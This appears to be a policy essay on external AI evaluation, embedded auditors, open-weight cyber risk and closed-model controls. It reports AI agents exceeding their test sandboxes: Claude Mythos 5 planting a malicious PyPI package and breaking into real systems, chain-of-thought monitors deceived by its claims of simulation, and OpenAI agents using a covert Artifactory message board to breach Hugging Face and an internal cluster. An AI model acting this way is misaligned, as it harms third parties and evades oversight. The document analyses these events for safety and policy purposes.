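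An auditor with access to a model's internal states can read and change the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The auditor can also calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and so search for weaknesses systematically. A developer can offer this access through an interface without handing over the weights. Auditors can use it to partly test claims about why a model acted as it did, for example that it behaved well because it judged a request harmful and not because it recognised a test, but methods for reading internal states are still immature.

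An auditor who holds the full weights can also train the model further. This is the most direct way to find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards or bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss. The developer can't watch the tests, limit their number or replace the model halfway through, and other researchers with the same weights can repeat the tests. The auditor still can't check most claims about training, or claims about the service around the model, such as how well the developer's filters work.

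An auditor needs access to documents and staff to check what the company did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access because a model can do serious damage inside a company long before release, and the risk depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo, a research organisation that tests models for deception, wants to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its argument is hard to fault, because querying the model a company sells cannot reveal whether the company's monitors cover all its internal models.

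Documents can help outsiders check more. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it read both redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot. METR describes the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

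In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have learned the size of the speed-up, or how close the models were to the threshold, by querying Claude.

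The published record since 2024 supports the part of Casper and colleagues' argument about information from outside the model especially well. It also shows that the kinds of access can't be ordered so that each includes the one before it. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can examine the whole model but can't see any of Moonshot's files, while an evaluator inside a closed company may read its private reports without ever having the weights.

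### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Both also signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to independent evaluation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company is giving evaluators access to some safety-relevant information instead of publishing it. The information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will examine it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares the six METR staff to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. The METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news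 report that quotes the terms (Sizov, 2026). Other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give their own versions of the terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for all four evaluators.

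| Evaluator | Scope | Publication and redaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff; models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture; METR may say whether it thinks them justified | Sizov |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz |
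| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); a second study of its monitors | Independent reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | OpenAI; Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Transluce |
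| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal states of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings | Mowshowitz |

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies supply access and tokens (the units they use to measure model usage). Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs. Goodfire's case is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for over $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

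OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators fall short of what its chief executive promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff on an approved list, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

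Apollo's agreement does have the advantage of giving evaluators specific claims to test. Two of these are that training did not encourage models to subvert control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Apollo had proposed this method in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and it partly answers Cotra's complaint that companies don't make falsifiable claims. Apollo also warns there that embedded evaluators may achieve little if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

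Anthropic's terms are better on paper, but METR's first major report from its work there contains much less evidence than those terms might suggest. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

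Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which goes well beyond the narrow categories it announced in October. The work had begun in August, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason, but a company would also want to hide such information from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it had to leave out.

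### Anthropic's search for security incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test the model had to retrieve hidden text from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

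Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (logs of what a model wrote and did) from tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to search them, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

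Anthropic then expanded the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the wider search worked. But the first scan could miss an incident that left no recognisable trace, and the second relied on a Claude model to do the reading. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors also treated this as true.

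An outsider with query access could not have found the incidents, because the logs are private. One of the models was for internal research only, and another was an early version that Anthropic later replaced. A researcher might have found the underlying tendency by building a similar exercise with a faulty connection. When Anthropic did this afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent. But the researcher would have had to think of the test first, and Anthropic had never tried one with such mixed signals and no legitimate solution. The safeguards on a released model could also have hidden the tendency, and Anthropic had run its own tests without them.

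Internal states are relevant to a separate question, why Claude did it. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. It has since concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Their analysis of its internal states gave only weak evidence that its statements did not match what it was computing. The restarts were more persuasive, and this simpler method requires only a transcript and a way to restart the model. An outsider with both could have challenged the July explanation. Anthropic has now published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can at least check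 its interpretation.

If the weights had been public, researchers could have run the faulty exercise thousands of times without filters, and they might well have noticed the tendency sooner. They would still not have known about the four incidents, because weights don't record past use. No one could run a search like Anthropic's across all the copies of an open-weight model, because whoever runs each copy decides whether to keep logs.

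Only someone with access to Anthropic's records and staff could have found the missing transcripts. That person could have asked how the company chose the 141,000, requested a list of every test the same outside partner had built, and compared the list with records of network connections. Anthropic's own staff found the gap while preparing material for an outside evaluator, so an audit can evidently be useful before the auditors have read anything.

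METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The investigation matters because the account so far is Anthropic's own. The company's admission that it missed an incident is credible because it had little to gain from making it. It has more to gain from concluding that the incidents aren't a new kind of misbehaviour and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

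### Objections to outside evaluators

Some critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of the companies that grant them access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

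There is decent evidence that METR doesn't suppress bad news about the companies that host it. Its review of an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what had changed. Donations pay for METR's work, and it has a policy of disclosing any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But being willing to criticise companies doesn't give METR authority over them. An evaluator that needs an invitation to return has a reason to be tactful, and METR also uses the companies' free tokens for its own research and engineering. Bank examiners don't have this problem, because the bank can't ask them to leave. Embedded evaluators can help the public learn what a developer did, but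 unless a law gives someone the power to act on their findings, the main penalty they can impose is bad publicity.

Companies also object that openness would expose trade secrets. Embedded evaluation partly addresses this, because an evaluator can read a document without publishing it. Under Transluce's agreement, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This protects against executives who might bury a result, though not against a board that agrees with them. Secrecy also hinders research, because researchers who see only an evaluator's verdict can't check or improve the method. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards from judgments it can't inspect.

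Evaluators could leak what they learn, or someone could steal it from them. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sorts the information METR holds into six levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Keeping evaluators on the company's premises and devices, as OpenAI does, should reduce the risk further. A leak would still be possible, but companies run the same risk with thousands of their own employees.

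The shortage of evaluators may be harder to fix. Apollo has six people at OpenAI, and METR is working at both companies. Evaluators need people who understand frontier models well enough to find what the developer missed, and most such people work for developers or used to. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least for METR, which had raised about $71 million in commitments by August 2026. Small teams can still find problems, as when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Open release avoids much of the shortage for questions that can be answered from the weights alone, because any university or government with enough computing power can test the model without an invitation.

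## The argument that releasing weights adds danger

Anyone who can download a model to test it can also download it to misuse it. The case against publishing the weights of a powerful model rests on four premises:

1. The model can help people do serious harm.
2. Its safeguards do not survive release.
3. The release adds to what attackers can already do.
4. Defenders cannot adapt before attackers make use of it.

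The argument holds only if all four premises are true. A dangerous model adds little danger if criminals already have one as good, or if defenders have already fixed the flaws it would exploit. If the premises are all true, though, the developer can do little about the harm afterwards, because nobody can recall the weights. Thinking Machines Lab publishes open-weight models and so has a reason to play down the danger, but it accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that the misuse risks are real.

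Most of the evidence concerns hacking, which can be tested more directly than most other kinds of harm. Researchers can build a copy of a company's network and see whether a model can break in.

### What open-weight models can do

To break into a computer, a hacker usually needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the computer's software, and an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The worst exploits allow arbitrary code execution, meaning the hacker can run any program on the victim's computer.

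*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, uses two kinds of hacking test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each on a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more. Each model had five attempts at every task.

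The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to finish the attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gave each model ten runs.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, was the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested. It did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated network. AISI could not tell whether it stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain such a long task.

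AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a similar body in the American government, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

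The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for partial progress towards an exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives scores of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 76.2 for the leading American models. Neither Chinese model achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so on an average of 20.

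The Decoder suggests that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. An American official had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset built from Fable's answers would contain few examples of how to hack. This explanation is speculation, and a developer that wants the ability can train for it directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai did this with its next model, GLM-5.3, by letting it practise on security tasks in controlled environments.

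Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. In September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, a finding cited in Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to the results tabulated in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

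Those are success rates of 12 and 14 per cent, and a difference of six attempts could easily be chance. The difference is even weaker evidence if the 410 attempts were ten tries at each of the 41 flaws, as seems likely, because a model that can exploit a flaw once will often do it again. On a separate set of 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Vonk also describes an Anthropic researcher who set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

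Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits from a finding that free Chinese models are dangerous. The finding also helps justify its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. The security firm Irregular ran it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though behind the leading closed ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured its ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai itself warned about the model's abilities and held back the weights for two weeks, though its commercial interest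 is the opposite of Anthropic's.

A model that succeeds in these tests could still fail at a real crime. The simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a path through it. AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it and gives it initial access. An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that someone with a working browser exploit must still set up a malicious website and get victims to visit it. These are good reasons to doubt that a downloaded model could bring down a well-run bank, but they are less reassuring about dental practices and town councils, many of which run small, weakly defended systems.

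### Safeguards after release

People who hold a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Testers also found that recent Chinese models would help with offensive hacking even with their refusals in place. This is the least seriously disputed of the four premises.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. These refusals may still deter casual misusers, such as bored teenagers, but they would hardly delay a professional criminal.

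A developer could also avoid the problem by publishing a model that never learned the dangerous skill and so needs no safeguard to suppress it. Thinking Machines Lab is researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. Hacking looks hard to separate, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw needs to understand how someone might exploit it. A model without that knowledge would probably be worse at ordinary programming.

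### Marginal risk

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Showing that a model can write a convincing fraudulent email does not establish marginal risk, because fraudsters could already write such emails. Under their framework, an assessor names a specific threat, works out how much of it exists already and how well current defences cope, and then asks what the open model adds and how easily people could defend against the addition. They found that most earlier research on misuse had skipped some of these steps.

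To illustrate the calculation, suppose that criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks on hospitals in a year without a release and 130 with one, and that each attack would cause $2 million of damage.

- Harm without the release: 100 × $2 million = $200 million
- Harm with the release: 130 × $2 million = $260 million
- Marginal risk: $260 million − $200 million = $60 million

Blaming the model for all $260 million would overstate its effect more than four times. Its marginal risk also depends heavily on what else is available. If a slightly weaker model were already free to download, criminals might manage 128 attacks without the new one, which would then add only $4 million in damage. Defenders can also change the result. If hospitals used the new model to find their own weaknesses and cut the average damage to $1.5 million, the 130 attacks would cost $195 million, and the release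 would have reduced the harm by $5 million.

This method can miss small additions that accumulate. Suppose yearly harm starts at $200 million and each new model raises it by 5 per cent. After ten releases, it is $326 million. No single release added more than $16 million, so each developer could fairly describe its own contribution as small. An assessor who compares each model only with its predecessor would miss the total increase of $126 million.

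A related problem arises when several developers release similar models at about the same time. If two companies each have a model that would raise the number of attacks from 100 to 130, and both publish, the harm is $260 million, the same as if only one had. Each release therefore has a marginal risk of zero, although together they cause $60 million of damage. Marginal risk is a sensible test for one company's decision but a poor one for a rule that applies to all of them, which should be judged against a world in which none of them released such a model.

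Something like this accumulation happened in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 was a moderate improvement on GLM-5.2, and neither could complete an exploit on ExploitBench in the government tests. GLM-5.3 followed about a month after Kimi K3 and completed one in roughly an eighth of its attempts. Anthropic and the two institutes ran the benchmark separately, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, open-weight models seem to have gone from completing no exploits to completing a fair number in under three months. Moonshot's early results for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, suggested it might be better still.

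How much danger releasing weights adds depends on the attacker. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants by traditional methods. For such a team, a downloadable model may save time without making many new attacks possible. Saxe also notes that AI has been able to write persuasive fraudulent messages for a few years, but this has not transformed crime.

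But Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* also supports the case against release. Saxe argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the companies that run them employ people to spot and block abuse. No such staff watch an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machine. Saxe adds that no single task holds most criminal groups back, and that they could gain a great deal from private AI agents that help with many tasks, such as breaking in, staying hidden and spreading through a network. If so, the release most helps groups that know what they want to do but are short of skilled staff. The hacking tests don't measure this directly, because they score a model working alone, not a criminal working with one.

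### How far open models trail closed ones

The further the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, the more time defenders have to prepare for it. Researchers measure this gap by finding a closed model that scored about the same as the open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

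CAISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability separately and found it level with Claude Opus 4.6, as AISI had on its narrow tasks. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and combined the results of several benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Both institutes are government bodies with no model to sell, and they mostly used different questions, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. CAISI put GLM-5.2's general ability further behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

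Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for programming, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Training on public test questions may make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Anthropic's comparison implies a shorter gap, since GLM-5.3 nearly matched a model Anthropic had announced less than five months before Z.ai published the weights.

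| Open-weight model | Closed model or frontier it matched | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | Earlier frontier models | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
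| GLM-5.2, combined benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, combined index | The closed frontier | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.3, exploit tests | Claude Mythos Preview (nearly) | Under 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |

The estimates differ because they come from different tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even at release. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its study covers only hacking. AISI also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.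 A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 came close to reproducing one of them.

Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek $0.28, so an attacker could attempt about 45 such tasks with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of leading American models, and reports that security researchers are concerned about how accessible hacking tools are becoming.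 A lower price matters most for crimes that make a small profit from each of many victims.

The gap measures how long defenders have to prepare, which is how AISI presents it, but it is a poor measure of marginal risk. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to find the limit of what they could do, and the public can't use those versions. A criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, or who has no access to the model, as with Mythos Preview, gains nothing from it while it is ahead. For that person, the open release may be the first chance to use a model of that level.

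### Whether defenders can adapt in time

A few months may be plenty of time to protect a web browser but far too little to protect a hospital. The best direct evidence is about browsers. Software makers often publish a fix in their source code days before the update reaches users, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. This used to take time and considerable skill.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 had been spent on setup and testing. The researchers had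 already tried and failed to attack Chrome with the same model, at a similar total cost.

Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which is fast for software but evidently not always fast enough. The researchers reported a previously unknown flaw that the latest attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October. They recommend that developers keep security fixes private until an update is ready and get it to users sooner. Large browser makers can do both, but old medical scanners and factory controllers may go years without an update, and many of their owners have no security staff. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

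Saxe is more optimistic, arguing that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. They can also run the same open models as attackers. Saxe adds that the outcome depends on who adopts these tools and how quickly. These advantages help a large software company, but they may do little for the companies and public bodies that install its updates late, and an attacker needs only one neglected machine to get in.

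Others think it hardly matters whether defenders are ready, because the models will spread regardless. A column in Lawfare predicts that everyone will be able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on strengthening their defences. That may well be the right policy, but it doesn't refute the premises of the argument that releasing weights adds danger. A release can add danger even if someone else would have published a similar model a year later, and a year's delay would still be worthwhile if defenders used it. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available.

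### Evidence of actual attacks

The weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month when Lambert published *The Cyber Risk Discourse Is Broken* on 6 October. Lambert argued that critics of open weights had in effect made a testable prediction when they warned of unprecedented harm once models reached the level of Mythos. GLM-5.3 had reached that level, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, with more incidents but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by early October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

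Lambert has a stake in the reputation of open models, but this is a fair test of the more extreme warnings, because a disaster would be hard to miss even if nobody could say which model had caused it. Lambert quotes one such warning from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

The absence of known attacks is much weaker evidence against a moderate increase in crime. A month is short, as criminals need time to adopt a tool, and victims often take longer than that to discover a break-in. Misuse of open models is also harder to observe. Saxe cites two of the best-known accounts of hackers using AI agents, and both came from Anthropic. Anthropic could describe what the hackers had done because they had used Claude on computers where the company kept records. If they had downloaded GLM-5.3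 instead, no developer would have had records to publish. The public record will therefore tend to contain more misuse of closed models than of open ones, whichever kind criminals prefer.

Events later in October made Lambert less confident. A rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and one in the software-development platform GitLab, led people to call the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then had a major security incident. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might have been the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. Lambert also gave more credit to those who had warned of a period of instability without predicting collapse.

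These events don't settle the question either. A record number of disclosures could be a sign that defenders are searching harder. A disclosure or a theft also seldom reveals which model, if any, someone used. Better evidence might come from police who recover a model and its records from a criminal's computer, or from a study of whether attacks rise after major open releases and not at other times. For now, there is strong evidence that open-weight models can carry out attacks, but little that criminals have done serious damage with them.

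### Why biological risk is harder to assess

People who worry about open weights often worry about biological weapons as well as hacking, but the evidence on biology is of a different kind. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result is some evidence about the model's safeguards but almost none about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

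Researchers can run a hacking test through to a working exploit on an isolated computer. No responsible researcher will complete the equivalent test in biology, so they rely on substitutes such as exam questions or harmless laboratory exercises. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which downloading a model doesn't provide. To measure marginal risk, researchers would have to compare people who had the model with similar people who had only the internet and textbooks, using tasks realistic enough to be informative. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so the gap of four to seven months may not hold for biology.

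Lambert's kind of test wouldn't work for catastrophic biological attacks either. Hacking happens every day, so a large increase should eventually appear in the figures, but these attacks are very rare. Suppose the chance of one that would kill a million people is 1 in 10,000 each year, and a release doubles it. Expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 200, but there is still a 99 per cent chance that fifty years will pass without an attack, during which the release will look harmless.

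## How safe closed models are

Keeping a model's weights private avoids the dangers of releasing them, but it doesn't make the model safe. The developer keeps several controls that it would lose by releasing the weights. These controls protect people only if the developer uses them, and most stop working if someone steals the weights.

### What a closed developer can do

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block requests, ban accounts, repair a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several of these controls in use within a month of the model's release on 9 June. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block the answer if the user seems to want help with an attack. Anthropic deliberately sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets a request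 past them will usually gain little.

Researchers at Amazon got past these safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. Anthropic could apply this fix to every user at once.

Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code, so the bypass apparently added little danger. The company had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, because the US government had restricted the model over the bypass.

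### The breach of Hugging Face

Most of these controls apply to customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face while several of the controls were off. OpenAI had turned them off to measure the full ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks.

The models ran as agents, copies that could use tools and act over many steps. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The agents could fetch software through Artifactory, a package-storage program that OpenAI ran internally. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its longer technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

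| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and start using Artifactory as a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. An internal team notices some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
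| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings Artifactory down. OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8–10 July | Agents rebuild the message board, reach the internet again and find 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
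| 19–21 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. An alert starts an investigation, and OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and says so publicly |

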